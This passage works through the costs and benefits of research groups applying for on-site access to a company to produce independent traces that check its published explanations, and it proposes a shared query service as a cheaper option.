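Competing for access might take time away from research. In the earlier example of a company and a university, the university finishes 4 validation studies a year, so it would give up one study to spend three months on an application. If 1 application in 10 succeeds, ten groups together give up 10 studies for each place. If each study is worth 0.3 production traces, this is equivalent to losing 3 traces.

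If the successful group spent the year on site, it would also have to stop its other work, giving up 4 studies, worth 1.2 traces, and might produce 1 trace. If an outsider's trace were worth no more than the company's own, the group would do better to continue its own studies. But an independent trace could be worth much more, because researchers can use it to check whether the company's explanations are right. If it were worth five ordinary traces, the net gain would be 3.8 traces a year, enough to make up for the work spent on all ten applications in under ten months. Pressing for access therefore makes most sense for groups that want to check a company's claims rather than trace more of the same kind of prompts.

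Groups can also jointly request a query service, which would take each of them a few days instead of three months. If a company agreed, researchers could check its published graphs without having to win one of a few places.
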